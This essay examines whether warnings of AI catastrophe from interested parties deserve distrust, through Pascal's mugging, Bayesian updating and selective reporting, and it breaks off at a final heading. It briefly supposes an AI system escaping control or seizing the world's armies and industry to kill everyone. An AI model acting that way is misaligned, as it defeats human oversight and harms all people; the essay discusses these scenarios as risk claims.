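# Distrust of AI catastrophe warnings from people with something to gain

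## Pascal's mugging and the case for distrusting AI warnings

Some AI researchers, company heads and campaigners warn that advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Many people who reject these warnings think the technology is weaker than the warnings imply, or easier to control. Others reject the warnings without assessing the claims about AI. They point out that the people giving the warnings have something to gain, that a clever person can argue for almost anything, and that nobody has to accept a conclusion just because they can't find the mistake in the argument for it.

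This distrust goes back more than a decade, but it reached a much larger public in September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned that month from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and accused it and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) quoted the exchange in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* and called the rhetoric deranged. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson noted in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* that Coxon's post had drawn nearly 150 million views and that Anthropic was preparing a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion.

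Here, a warner is someone who says advanced AI may cause catastrophe, and a reassurer is someone who says it will not. Either is an interested party if they gain money, power, status or funding when others believe their claim, whether or not it is true.

### The dialogue in the alley

Critics of AI warnings often compare them to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger with no evidence makes a promise or threat so large that expected-value reasoning favors paying. (Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability.) The name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 post *Pascal's Mugging*, in which the stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to kill a number of simulated people too large to write down with all the atoms in the known universe. Yudkowsky, who later became prominent for warning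 about AI, was worried about how an AI would respond. A person would dismiss the threat, but an AI that did the calculation literally might let the tiny chance of the threat being real override all its other goals.

The best-known version is *Pascal's mugging*, a three-page dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009). A mugger who has forgotten to bring a gun stops Pascal in a dark alley and promises that if Pascal hands over his wallet, he will bring him double the money tomorrow. Pascal refuses, so the mugger raises the offer to ten times the money, or 100 livres. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger would keep such a promise at about 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the money, or 20,000 livres. Pascal sensibly replies that the larger promise is much harder to believe.

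So the mugger offers Pascal happy days of life instead of money. Pascal places no upper limit on the value of such days and considers twice as many exactly twice as good. The mugger now claims to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension who can grant any finite number of them. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has this power and will use it to keep the promise at one in 10 quadrillion. His wallet holds 10 livres, worth about one happy day, so a promise of 10 quadrillion days would be a fair trade. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, which gives Pascal 100 expected days in exchange for one. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

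Pascal never trusts the mugger. He remarks that the mugger's conduct that evening has not inspired confidence in his honesty, and his credence of one in 10 quadrillion already reflects that suspicion. The suspicion doesn't help Pascal, because the mugger can always raise the promise. It is a separate question whether Pascal's credence should have kept falling as the promise grew, as it did when the promise was in livres.

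### Three elements that come apart

Pascal's mugging combines a tiny probability, huge stakes, and a speaker who profits from being believed (the mugger element). People who call AI warnings a mugging rarely say which of the three they mean, and the distinction matters because each can occur without the others.

In 1942 physicists on what became the Manhattan Project asked whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recounts how Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others worked through the physics and found that it could not. The stakes were enormous, but nobody was trying to take anyone's money. The stakes are also enormous in asteroid defence, though a devastating impact in any given year is very unlikely. The astronomers who watch for one draw salaries, but other astronomers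 can check the orbits without taking their word. By contrast, someone who winds back the odometer on a used car is a mugger in the relevant sense, though only a few thousand dollars are at stake and the story is plausible. Bostrom's mugger starts with a similarly small fraud, offering to double Pascal's money by tomorrow.

In one version of Pascal's mugging, the speaker's honesty hardly matters. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub tries to get a pint out of a descendant of Pascal using only plausible facts about the long-term future and the minuscule chance that everyday actions affect it, so the listener doesn't have to take any claim of magic on trust. Common usage has moved even further from the original. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a 2015 post, criticizes a "bastardized version" of the term that covers any argument with low probabilities and huge stakes,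 whether or not it involves a mugger.

Critics of AI warnings cast the people giving them as the mugger, who gains if he is believed. Nick Szabo, in *Beware Pascal's Scams* (2012), warned against movements that ask people to worry about very improbable outcomes with very large consequences, and the word "scams" hints at a motive. Dylan Evans (2015), in *The Great AI Swindle*, retells Bostrom's dialogue and applies it to "unfriendly AI". He argues that smart people fall for the trick because it flatters their narcissism and gives some of them "a lucrative income stream". Bram Cohen, the programmer who created BitTorrent, imagines a stranded alien who asks for $20 for ship repairs and promises a bazillion dollars in return, and says that a planet of people who fell for this would ruin itself. He then criticizes AI safety institutes that have raised money and, in his view, accomplished next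 to nothing.

### "Ten per cent is not Pascalian"

The standard reply is that the probabilities are far too large for this to be a Pascal's mugging. In *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a blogger reports asking people working in AI safety for their odds of human extinction within ten years and getting figures like 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%. None of them put the odds at one in a sextillion and argued that the septillions of future people still made the work worthwhile. Company leaders have also given estimates. According to Noah Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, OpenAI's Sam Altman once said about 2%, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei has repeatedly said 25% and once said 10%. Amodei describes the outcome more loosely, as things going "really, really badly".

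People reason about such odds all the time. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* extends the point to risks a few orders of magnitude below 1 in 10 or 1 in 100, and *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* draws the line at around 1 in 10,000. The calculation also doesn't need to include the "billions of imaginary future people" that Evans mocks. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) estimates that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save over eight million lives in expectation, counting only people alive now. (Gowers sits on the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute, and says he is very unsure how large the risk is.) Critics can still argue that any one person's chance of averting catastrophe is tiny, but that argument is about what to do and doesn't change how large the danger is.

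This reply works against the tiny-probability element, because Evans needs the odds to be absurdly small and never argues that they are. Readers who discussed Evans's essay on the forum LessWrong noticed that it moves from "improbable" to the kind of improbability that Pascal faced, and they suggested insurance as a better comparison.

The reply that a 10% risk is too high to count as a Pascal's mugging is much less effective against the mugger element. In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal supplies the probability himself. The mugger asks for it, accepts whatever Pascal says, and does the arithmetic from there. In the AI debate, the warners supply the 10%. If the mugger had announced a 10% chance of delivering the happy days, Pascal would have had no reason to adopt the figure, and a listener who doubts the warners' word has no more reason to adopt theirs or to accept a reply that relies on it.

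This argument does not depend on suspecting anyone of lying. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* questions where insiders' estimates come from, but cautions against reflexively calling every warning a scare tactic. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor grant that forecasters do not intend to mislead, but object that no validated method supports the numbers. They write that if they predicted an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, any sensible reader would ask for the evidence, since "probabilities carry no authority by themselves".

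People who warn of AI catastrophe can answer that the figure has other sources. Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the number is company marketing, but a weaker one to Narayanan and Kapoor, because disinterested researchers are also guessing.

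The blogger who collected the 10% and 20% figures is wary of groupthink among people who spend their days with other warners, and settles on "maybe 1%". Even this listener's discounted estimate is far above the tiny probabilities in Pascal's mugging. But the blogger's main stated reason for worrying at all is that the people building the technology say it might kill everyone, so the estimate still depends partly on their warnings.

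The warners' 10% is fifteen orders of magnitude higher than Pascal's one in 10 quadrillion. A listener who distrusts the warners and divides their figure by a thousand still gets 1 in 10,000, a risk that engineers and insurers would take seriously. To dismiss the warnings out of distrust, the listener needs a reason not to start from 10% at all.

### The objection, premise by premise

Set out in full, the distrust objection runs like this:

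1. Warners gain if people believe them.
2. Their arguments would sound good even if the conclusion were false.
3. Listeners cannot check the arguments for themselves.
4. So the arguments should move listeners little or not at all.

"Move" has a precise sense here, which an everyday example can show. A dog barks in the hall, and its owner wonders whether someone is at the door. Before the bark, the owner would have put the chance at 1 in 10, or odds of 1 to 9. This is the prior, the probability a person gives a claim before taking a particular piece of evidence into account. Suppose the dog barks 90% of the time when there is a visitor and 10% of the time when there isn't. The bark is then nine times as probable if someone is there as if no one is, and that nine is the likelihood ratio. Updating means multiplying the prior odds by this ratio, which gives 9 to 9, an even chance that someone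 is at the door.

Suppose the dog also barks at squirrels, and so barks 45% of the time when nobody is there. The ratio drops to 2, the odds become 2 to 9, and the owner should think a visitor about 18% likely. If the dog barks 90% of the time whether or not anyone is there, the ratio is 1 and the bark should leave the owner's estimate at 1 in 10.

The argument therefore depends mainly on premise 2, that persuasive warnings would be nearly as common in a world where AI was safe. Evans says it is easy to make the sums give the answer you want. Cohen calls the doom arguments "rank speculation" and says that equally plausible stories point towards an AI utopia that people ought to hurry along. Szabo argues more generally that, outside lotteries, a low probability estimate nearly always reflects poor evidence, which leaves a lot of room for invention. Yudkowsky, in the 2007 post, wondered whether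 his own refusal to pay came from an instinct against arguments "anyone could make". Alexander, who defends the warners, coined "epistemic learned helplessness" for turning that instinct into a policy. If Cohen is right, though, the reassurers' stories would also sound good even if they were false.

Premise 1 explains why someone might produce such arguments in a safe world, but critics disagree about what the gain is. Thomas Dekeyser, who has written a history of people refusing technology, argued in NPR's *Could AI kill us all?* (2026) that talk of existential risk makes AI look all-powerful, which helps companies seeking immense investment. In *Will AI Kill Us All?*, the philosopher Michael LaBossiere (2026) suspects regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms they are meant to restrain, because rich companies can comply with them and new competitors can't. Evans and Cohen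 were thinking of donations to small institutes. Newport doubts that money explains it, since he reckons Anthropic and OpenAI could stop building their most dangerous systems with essentially no effect on projected revenue. He guesses that the explanation is an ideology in which the builders see themselves as prophets. Because these accusations differ and are aimed at different people, evidence for one does little to support the others.

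Premise 3 is the most plausible as a description of ordinary life. Homeland Security News Wire observes that most people cannot assess the most advanced AI for themselves and must trust those building it. Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* says more bitterly that people who can't see inside the labs can only wonder whether the insiders are building an extinction machine or committing fraud. But the premise can hold for some claims and fail for others. Where it fails, the first two premises stop mattering, because someone with the right expertise can check the claim directly, as a physicist who distrusted Bethe could have done by redoing the calculation.

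Even if all three premises hold, "not at all" is a much stronger conclusion than "little". It requires a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, which means the warners would be just as likely to say the same things whether or not the danger was real. Even then, listeners would only be left with their prior estimate of the risk, so the premises don't support the inference "they're selling something, so it won't happen".

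People also disagree about what the prior should be, and the motives of those giving the warnings don't settle it. Most new technologies, such as malaria vaccines, have a negligible chance of ending humanity, and a listener who groups AI with them will start with a credence close to Pascal's in the mugger's claim. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* groups AI with nuclear bombs and bioengineering instead.

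## Whether larger claimed stakes make a warning less believable

Bostrom's Pascal judges promises of money more carefully than promises of happiness. He lowers his odds that the mugger will deliver as the mugger offers more livres, partly because he doubts that the mugger has that much. For happy days, he gives a single probability to cover any promise before he hears what the promise is.

The philosopher Peter Baumann objected to that step in *Counting on numbers* (2009), a short reply to Bostrom. He starts with a game in which two players each name a number and the higher number wins. Few people would agree to go first. In a second version, the first player names n, the second names m, and the second player wins if m × 1/n is greater than 1. This is the same game, because m × 1/n is greater than 1 only when m is greater than n. Pascal goes first in this game when he names the odds, and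 the mugger then names a reward big enough to beat them.

Baumann's remedy is to treat a promise as less likely to be kept the more it offers. People already reason this way about their savings when they expect a bank to pay the 4% interest it offers but doubt a stranger who offers 400%.

### How fast credence has to fall

Pascal should keep his wallet only if his doubt grows faster than the mugger's promise. He puts the odds that the mugger will deliver at 1 in 10 quadrillion, so a promise of 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) days is a fair trade for the wallet, which is worth one day. The mugger then multiplies the promise by 100, to 10¹⁸ days. If Pascal becomes ten times more skeptical, he still expects ten days and should hand over the wallet. His credence must fall a hundredfold to make the trade fair again, and further to make refusing clearly better.

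According to *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, a mugger can always find a reward large enough to persuade someone whose credence in the offer shrinks more slowly than the reward grows. If credence shrinks at least as fast, anyone who turns down a small offer will also turn down every larger one.

Explaining why credence should shrink that fast is harder. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues Bostrom's dialogue. Pascal puts the chance of receiving x days at 1 / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000)), so no promise is worth more than a millionth of a day to him. The mugger then brings in a boss, who claims that whenever he promises x days, 2ˣ colleagues silently promise the same. Pascal's expected gain is now infinite, and it stays infinite when he divides it by 1,000 quadrillion because the story sounds crazy. He can escape by adopting a credence that falls exponentially,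 but when the mugger asks what reason he has for the new formula, apart from wanting to keep his wallet, Pascal admits that he has none.

Pascal had a reason to doubt larger promises of livres, because large sums are hard to come by. The LessWrong post *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* rejects Baumann's reply because magic removes this limit. If the mugger can conjure up happy days at all, a quadrillion may be no harder for him than ten. Pascal's credence should then depend on whether the mugger has magic and would use it to keep his promise, and neither has to become less likely as the promise gets larger.

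One reader of that post argued that the odds of the mugger keeping his promise do vary with what he promises. If he claims he will keep any promise, and then promises only an easy card trick, he will probably manage it. The reply was that a card trick needs no magic. Small promises are more believable because there are ordinary ways to keep them, but once a promise is too big for any ordinary method, its odds depend only on the chance that the mugger can do magic.

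Pascal has another reason for suspicion: a large lie is as easy to tell as a small one. A con man who understands expected value will name a number large enough to outweigh his victim's doubt, so hearing such a number is evidence of a con. This might justify cutting the credence a thousandfold. But a con man who says 10¹⁸ would just as readily say 10²⁰, so Pascal learns little more from hearing the larger number, and it doesn't necessarily justify another hundredfold cut.

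### Hanson's penalty and the hole in the sky

In a 2007 comment that *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* quotes, the economist Robin Hanson suggested that a random person's claim to control what happens to huge numbers of people should be only weakly correlated with what does happen to them. Suppose the fate of 20 quadrillion people depends on one person's decision. Hardly any of them can be that person, so the chance that Pascal is that person is something like 1 in 20 quadrillion. If the mugger doubles the number of people, the chance halves, so the expected number of people helped stays the same and the mugger gains nothing by raising his offer.

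This is a better argument than Baumann's because it explains why credence should fall and how fast. But, as *tactics against antipascal mugging* points out, the penalty depends on the number of people affected, so it doesn't apply if one person suffers all the harm. Bostrom's mugger offers all the happy days to Pascal himself, so the penalty as Hanson stated it doesn't cover the best-known version of the problem.

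*Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky, 2013) raises a more serious difficulty. In its thought experiment, a mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives for five dollars. (A googolplex is a 1 followed by a googol zeros, and a googol is a 1 followed by a hundred zeros.) The listener applies the penalty, which puts the odds that the mugger is honest at one in a googolplex, and refuses. The mugger then tears open the sky, and the listener still refuses. Nothing the mugger does can overcome those odds, because no experience that fits into a human brain could be a googolplex times more probable if he is honest than if he isn't.

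A few days later the same listener, a physicist, sees a colleague's simple new equations for dark energy, which fit all the telescope data. The equations also imply that humanity's descendants could one day create a googolplex of people, which would give people alive today influence over that many lives. So the physicist has to reject the equations too, however good the data are.

Yudkowsky proposed a partial solution. Suppose the listener starts with odds of 1 in N that he can save N lives, and the hole in the sky is a billion times more probable if the mugger is honest. The odds rise to a billion in N, and multiplying by N lives gives a billion expected lives saved, whatever N is. The listener therefore pays in proportion to the evidence and ignores the size of the promise. Yudkowsky called this reasoning "a bit suspicious", because the listener hands over the money while practically certain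 that it will do no good. If he saw the hole in the sky himself, he would conclude that his original odds had been badly wrong.

None of this causes trouble at the scale of the AI debate. Yudkowsky considers a case where the people of Earth, about 100 billion so far, determine the fate of 10⁸⁰ centuries of future life. The penalty sets the prior at around 10⁻⁶⁸. Evidence has to double the odds 226 times to overcome that, and he thinks that looking around a room on Earth is enough. If the stakes are the eight billion people now alive, 33 doublings are enough. Knowing that someone works at one of the few companies building the most powerful AI systems provides many of these, because it narrows the field from eight billion people to some thousands.

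The penalty also applies only to claims about influence. An asteroid could kill everyone even if no particular person could stop it, so the number of victims is no reason to doubt the astronomer who calculates its orbit. A listener can use Hanson's argument against "your donation will save humanity" but not against "this technology could kill everyone". *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* also shows that someone who ignored the evidence about influence would have to start by putting humanity's chance of doing anything about global warming at one in hundreds of billions, because a fix would affect people for centuries or millennia.

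### A planet that pays every con artist

Cohen's argument against paying the stranded alien doesn't need an exact credence. His planet of believers ruins itself because paying attracts con artists. Suppose one real alien and ten impostors would turn up if nobody paid, but a reputation for paying attracts 10,000 impostors. The chance that any given claimant is real then falls from 1 in 11 to about 1 in 10,000.

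Cohen recommends replying politely that you would gladly help a real alien, but this one looks human, and money given to a con artist won't be there when a real alien lands, so you would like some evidence. The point about the real alien is stronger than it looks, because a mugger can outbid any ordinary use of $20 by promising more, but he can't so easily outbid keeping the $20 for someone whose equally vast promise is true.

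The argument is about how to treat claimants, and it depends on their finding out how earlier claimants were treated. If Pascal could pay in complete secrecy, his payment would attract no new muggers, and he would face the original calculation again. Asking for evidence also works only if an honest claimant could produce some in time.

Cohen's argument has some force against its target, AI safety institutes that ask for money. Donors who fund any sufficiently frightening story will hear more frightening stories, just as investors who reward soothing ones will hear more of those. But these incentives don't affect the danger itself. A mugger makes threats because people pay, whereas a badly designed AI system is no more likely to escape control because somebody funded an institute to study it. The argument is a good reason for donors to demand evidence before they give, but it is no reason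 to think AI is safe.

### The anti-mugger

Another response is that refusing the mugger might also bring a vast reward. In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, a stranger tells Pascal that someone else in the alley might give him 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for turning the mugger down. Pascal hadn't considered this anti-mugger because nobody had mentioned him. If an anti-mugger is as likely as an honest mugger, the two rewards cancel, and Pascal can decide on the basis of the ten livres. Hiller and Hasan model this on the "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager, the historical Pascal's argument for betting on God. The objection is that some other god might punish people who take the bet.

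The two possibilities cancel only if their probabilities are almost exactly equal. Suppose Pascal puts the odds of an honest mugger and of an anti-mugger at about 1 in 10 quadrillion each, but thinks the honest mugger is 1% more likely. With 10¹⁸ days at stake, that 1% difference is worth one expected day, which is as much as the wallet is worth to him. With 10²⁰ days at stake, it is worth a hundred. Yudkowsky rejects the symmetry argument because the two probabilities need not match, and the mugger has at least said that he will deliver.

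Hiller and Hasan reply that the mugger's word shouldn't help him. Someone with unlimited powers would hardly bother with a wallet containing ten livres, while someone without them might well want it, so the request is evidence against the powers. This answers the point about the mugger's word, but it doesn't show that the two sides are exactly equal. They rely on the weaker claim that Pascal has no reason to favor either side.

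Hiller and Hasan limit this argument. A car's emissions might conceivably improve the climate, but they are more likely to make it worse, so a driver can't treat the two possibilities as cancelling out. AI warnings are closer to the car case than to the alley case. A precaution could backfire, for instance if careful developers slow down and careless ones overtake them, and Cohen's AI utopia might be worth hurrying towards. These possibilities are serious, with mechanisms behind them, and might even outweigh the warnings. But someone has to estimate them, because there is no reason to expect them to cancel the warnings out.

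### Who chooses the number

Bostrom's mugger chooses how many extra days of life to promise Pascal and claims to control whether he gets them. Someone who warns that AI could kill everyone usually does neither. The warning implies eight billion deaths because that is how many people there are, and the warner can't raise the number to 80 billion to persuade a skeptical listener. Heads of AI companies are a partial exception because they are building the systems they warn about and so have some control over the outcome.

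Optimists about AI can look more like Bostrom's mugger than people who warn of catastrophe do. A founder may ask investors for money now and promise unlimited abundance later. He claims he can deliver this reward, and he can make the promise as large as he likes. If larger promises deserve less belief, so does his.

Claims of larger AI catastrophes deserve somewhat less belief than claims of smaller ones, because every disaster that kills everyone also kills a million people, but most ways of killing a million people would leave billions alive. How much less belief they deserve depends on the mechanism. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid could kill many people in one region but has no obvious way of reaching everyone else. An AI system that had taken control of the world's armies and industry might be able to kill eight billion people about as easily as one billion.

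Extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people as an AI disaster that kills a million. Someone who gives the smaller disaster a 10% chance would have to put the chance of extinction at 1 in 80,000 or lower for it to carry no more expected deaths. That could be the right estimate, but justifying it would take an argument about how such disasters spread or stop, not just the size of the claimed stakes.

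Estimates of future populations are much easier to inflate. One billion people living on Earth at any time for another billion years comes to about 10 quadrillion lives, over a million times the number alive today. Including the rest of the reachable universe, as Yudkowsky does, increases the total by dozens of orders of magnitude. A speaker can move between these totals without learning anything new about AI. If he moves to a larger one whenever his audience lowers its estimate of the odds, he is acting as the second player in Baumann's game.

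### A pint to save humanity

Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* is the hardest case for all these replies, because its mugger takes his big number from published estimates of humanity's future instead of inventing it. He hands the estimates to Pascal's descendant, and Pascal checks them online. The mugger then says that a secret organization is about to release a plague that will kill everyone, which Pascal gives one chance in a billion. The mugger adds that the brewery behind Pascal's beer also develops vaccines, is £2 short on its electricity bill, and will finish the cure in time if Pascal buys him a pint. Pascal gives this second story one chance in a million. The combined odds are 1 in a quadrillion, so with 10 quadrillion future lives at stake, buying the pint saves ten lives in expectation.

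Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out early anyway. That still leaves a tenth of a life, and Pascal buys the pint. By the mugger's figure of 20,000 days in a lifetime, a tenth is about 2,000 days, though the mugger mistakenly says 200.

Baumann's advice to hear the promise before giving odds doesn't help, since this Pascal already knew the size of the future. Hanson's penalty doesn't clearly help either. Pascal would start with odds of about 1 in 10 quadrillion, but he would still save one life on average for the price of a beer. Yudkowsky noticed the same problem with his own mugger and added a second penalty, for complicated stories. This story, with its plague, vaccine-making brewery and unpaid bill, would get a large one. Cohen would refuse on principle, to keep other strangers in the pub from asking for drinks too.

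But Balfour's mugger has a second argument that doesn't depend on a stranger, which is that any errand might affect humanity's survival. Driving past an embassy, for example, slightly raises the chance of hitting an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal tries the symmetry argument, replying that the shop near the embassy has calming blue packaging that might keep some future leader from a rash decision. The mugger answers that two such stories are very unlikely to have exactly the same probability, so Pascal will have to spend his life comparing them. Hiller and Hasan think at least some of these risks do cancel, and they acknowledge that their argument works only for risks that cancel.

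The mugger has power over Pascal because his claim includes the future population. If Pascal counts only the eight billion people alive today and keeps the same odds, the pint saves eight millionths of a life, or about four hours. At £2, that is £250,000 per life saved. Pascal might or might not think that a good use of his money, but he could compare it with the price of a crash barrier or a vaccine, and the calculation would no longer determine which shop he drives to.

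Warnings about AI can pass the same test, as Gowers's calculation for people now alive showed. A warning that depends on 10 quadrillion future lives relies on the same kind of argument as the request for the pint.

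## How much the word of an interested party is worth

If a warning leaves out the quadrillions of future lives, a listener can treat it like any other testimony. The speaker says there is a danger, the listener can't easily check, and the speaker gains if believed. Drivers face this problem when a garage tells them they need new brakes.

### A thousand cars

Suppose 1,000 cars come in for a service and 200 of them have worn brakes. The mechanic, who earns money by replacing brakes, recommends new ones to the owners of 190 of those 200 cars, and also to 480 of the 800 owners whose brakes are fine. Of his 670 recommendations, 190 are correct. A driver who is told he needs new brakes should therefore raise his estimate that his are worn from 20% to about 28%.

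This is the updating rule from the barking dog, with a warning in place of the bark:

odds of danger after the warning = odds before it × P(warning given danger) / P(warning given no danger)

The likelihood ratio at the end measures how strong the warning is as evidence. For this mechanic it is 95% divided by 60%, or about 1.6. If he had nothing to gain and condemned only 5% of good brakes, the ratio would be 19, and his recommendation would raise the driver's estimate to 83%.

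If a mechanic recommends new brakes to everybody, his recommendation is not evidence either way, so the driver should go back to his earlier estimate of a 20% chance that he needs them, rather than drop to zero. He should also check where the 20% came from, and find another source if it was the mechanic's own leaflet.

The mechanic's interest matters because it makes him more likely to condemn good brakes. It makes no difference to the driver whether the mechanic is lying or has sincerely come to see wear everywhere. But his profit from repairs isn't enough reason to dismiss him, since a mechanic who depends on regular customers may still be right nearly every time.

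The same mechanic is much more believable when his advice loses him a sale. He tells 320 drivers with good brakes that their brakes are fine, but tells only 10 drivers with worn brakes the same thing, so a driver who hears this can lower his estimate of the chance that his brakes are worn to 3%. Likewise, an AI company that earns more when the public feels safe would be more believable when it reports a danger than when it denies one. If talk of doom attracts investors, as Dekeyser argues, the company would be more believable when it denies a danger.

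### Three heads out of ten flips

The mechanic gives only a verdict, but people who argue about AI usually give reasons too. A speaker can mislead with true reasons by choosing which ones to mention. Evidence is filtered when someone selects it because it supports one side.

Yudkowsky uses a coin to illustrate the problem in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007). The coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and the two possibilities are equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times out of sight and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. The chance that the coin favors heads could be almost anything, because it depends on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

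Suppose the speaker picked those three flips in advance and would have reported them whatever the result. Each head is twice as likely from a heads-biased coin as from a tails-biased one, so three heads are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as likely. The chance of a heads bias rises from 50% to 8 in 9, or 89%.

Now suppose the speaker wants people to think the coin favors heads, and reports three of the heads, picked at random, whenever there are at least three. A heads-biased coin gives him enough heads 99.7% of the time, but a tails-biased coin does too 70% of the time. The ratio is only 1.42, so the chance of a heads bias is about 59%.

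If the speaker reports every head, the other seven flips must have been tails. Seven tails and three heads are 16 times as likely from a tails-biased coin as from a heads-biased one, so the chance of a heads bias falls to 1 in 17, or about 6%.

Silence can be informative too. The speaker who names three heads whenever he can stays silent only if there were fewer than three, so his silence lowers the chance of a heads bias to about 1%. Listeners learn little when he does speak, because he can nearly always name three heads.

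Davis (2019), in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, points out that if a speaker doesn't lie, selective reporting never misleads a listener who knows the speaker's rule for choosing what to report. A listener who is wrong about the rule can be badly misled. If a coin lands heads 99% of the time, ten thousand flips will still produce about 100 tails, and a speaker who reports only those can convince a trusting listener that the coin nearly always lands tails.

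Real listeners are usually unsure which rule a speaker follows. Someone who thinks the three rules for reporting heads are equally likely should put the chance of a heads bias at about 57%. This is close to the 59% that applies when the speaker is known to report three heads whenever he can, because that kind of speaker is the most likely of the three to report three heads.

The host's rule matters in the same way in the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a game show with money behind one of three doors. The contestant picks door 1, the host opens door 2 to reveal an empty room, and the contestant may switch to door 3. The contestant sees the same empty room whichever rule the host follows, but the best choice depends on the rule. If the host always opens an empty door that the contestant didn't pick, switching wins two times in three. If he always opens door 2, whatever is behind it, doors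 1 and 3 are equally likely to have the money. If he opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the money, the contestant should stay with door 1.

### The clever arguer

Yudkowsky uses the "clever arguer" as an example of a speaker who filters evidence. Two sealed boxes are up for auction, and one contains a diamond. The arguer offers to work for whichever owner pays more, and the owner of box B wins. The arguer writes "therefore, box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of a page, then fills the space above with signs that favor box B, such as a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. He leaves out every sign that favors box A.

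His conclusion is worth nothing by itself, because he would have written the opposite for the other owner. (It could be worth a little if owners bid more when they see good signs on their own box.) But the blue stamp is real, and boxes with diamonds have blue stamps more often.

How much favorable signs should change a buyer's mind depends on how many he would expect with a diamond in the box and how many without one. Suppose a box with a diamond has four, five or six favorable signs, an empty box has two, three or four, and each number is equally likely. The arguer lists every sign the box has. The buyer starts out thinking a diamond is 50% likely, and the first two signs change nothing, since every box has at least two. The third raises the chance to 60%, the fourth raises it to 75%, and a fifth would make a diamond certain, since no empty box has more than four. But if the arguer stops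 after the fourth, the chance falls back to 50%, because an empty box is as likely to have exactly four signs as a box with a diamond.

Yudkowsky described this rise and sudden drop in a discussion under his post. One reader had argued that the buyer should lower his estimate as soon as a hired arguer begins to speak. Another reader replied that if lightning killed the arguer just after he announced which box he favored, the buyer's estimate should still be about 50%. The fact that somebody paid the arguer is no evidence against the box.

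Yudkowsky also warns against the excuse "That argument was filtered, therefore I can ignore it." Suppose a listener has seen seven of ten coin flips, all tails, which puts the chance of a heads bias below 1%. A speaker who favors heads truthfully reports that the other three were heads. The listener can't dismiss this report as selective, because the speaker has no other flips to hide. The three heads therefore count in full and raise the chance of a heads bias to 6%.

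People who have argued about AI for years are often in this listener's position. They already know the best arguments for their own side, so they can't assume that an opponent's point would look weaker if they knew what the opponent had left out. Newcomers who have heard only one side have much more reason to be careful.

### When an argument should lower belief

A driver asks a mechanic for proof that his brakes are worn, and the mechanic points to a faint scratch. The driver may reasonably feel better about the brakes than before he asked, because a mechanic who wanted the sale would have pointed to something worse if he could.

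*Biased information as anti-information* (2012), a page of notes on Gwern.net, includes a calculation of this effect. Each argument for a claim gets a quality score. The scores average 1.05 if the claim is true and 0.95 if false, with a standard deviation of 0.2 either way. A speaker presents his four best arguments, which score between 1.07 and 1.10, above the average for a true claim.

If the four arguments were picked at random, their likelihood ratio would be about 2.3 in favor of the claim. But if the speaker chose them as the strongest of ten, the other six must all have scored below 1.07, which is more likely if the claim is false. The ratio is then 0.40, and a listener who started at 50% should drop to 29%. If the speaker chose them from only six, the ratio is 1.29 and the listener should rise to 56%. The listener therefore needs some idea of how many arguments the speaker had to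 choose from.

People do seem to reason roughly this way. A mildly favorable argument can make people believe a claim less, which psychologists call the weak evidence effect. In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) predicted that it occurs only when listeners expect the speaker to be trying to persuade them and to lead with the strongest evidence. They tested this with a game called the Stick Contest, and a model of listeners who take the speaker's goals into account fitted the results better than the alternatives.

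The economist Bryan Caplan applied the idea to his own reading in a 2019 Econlib post. One of the smartest people he knows regularly sends him links that support "social justice", and Caplan finds them so weak that he now thinks less of the movement. He reasons that if even this friend can't defend it well, there is probably no good defense.

Several readers objected. One asked whether Caplan would think more of the movement if a fool had sent him a link with a coherent argument. Another made the better point that people almost never present the best case for what they believe, least of all on social media, where they post largely to show which side they are on.

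That objection applies to AI warnings, which many people see as headlines and short posts. A weak post about AI risk is poor evidence that the case is weak, and the same goes for a glib reply. A weak book would be better evidence, because its author had years to find stronger arguments and good reason to include them.

### Talk that nobody can check

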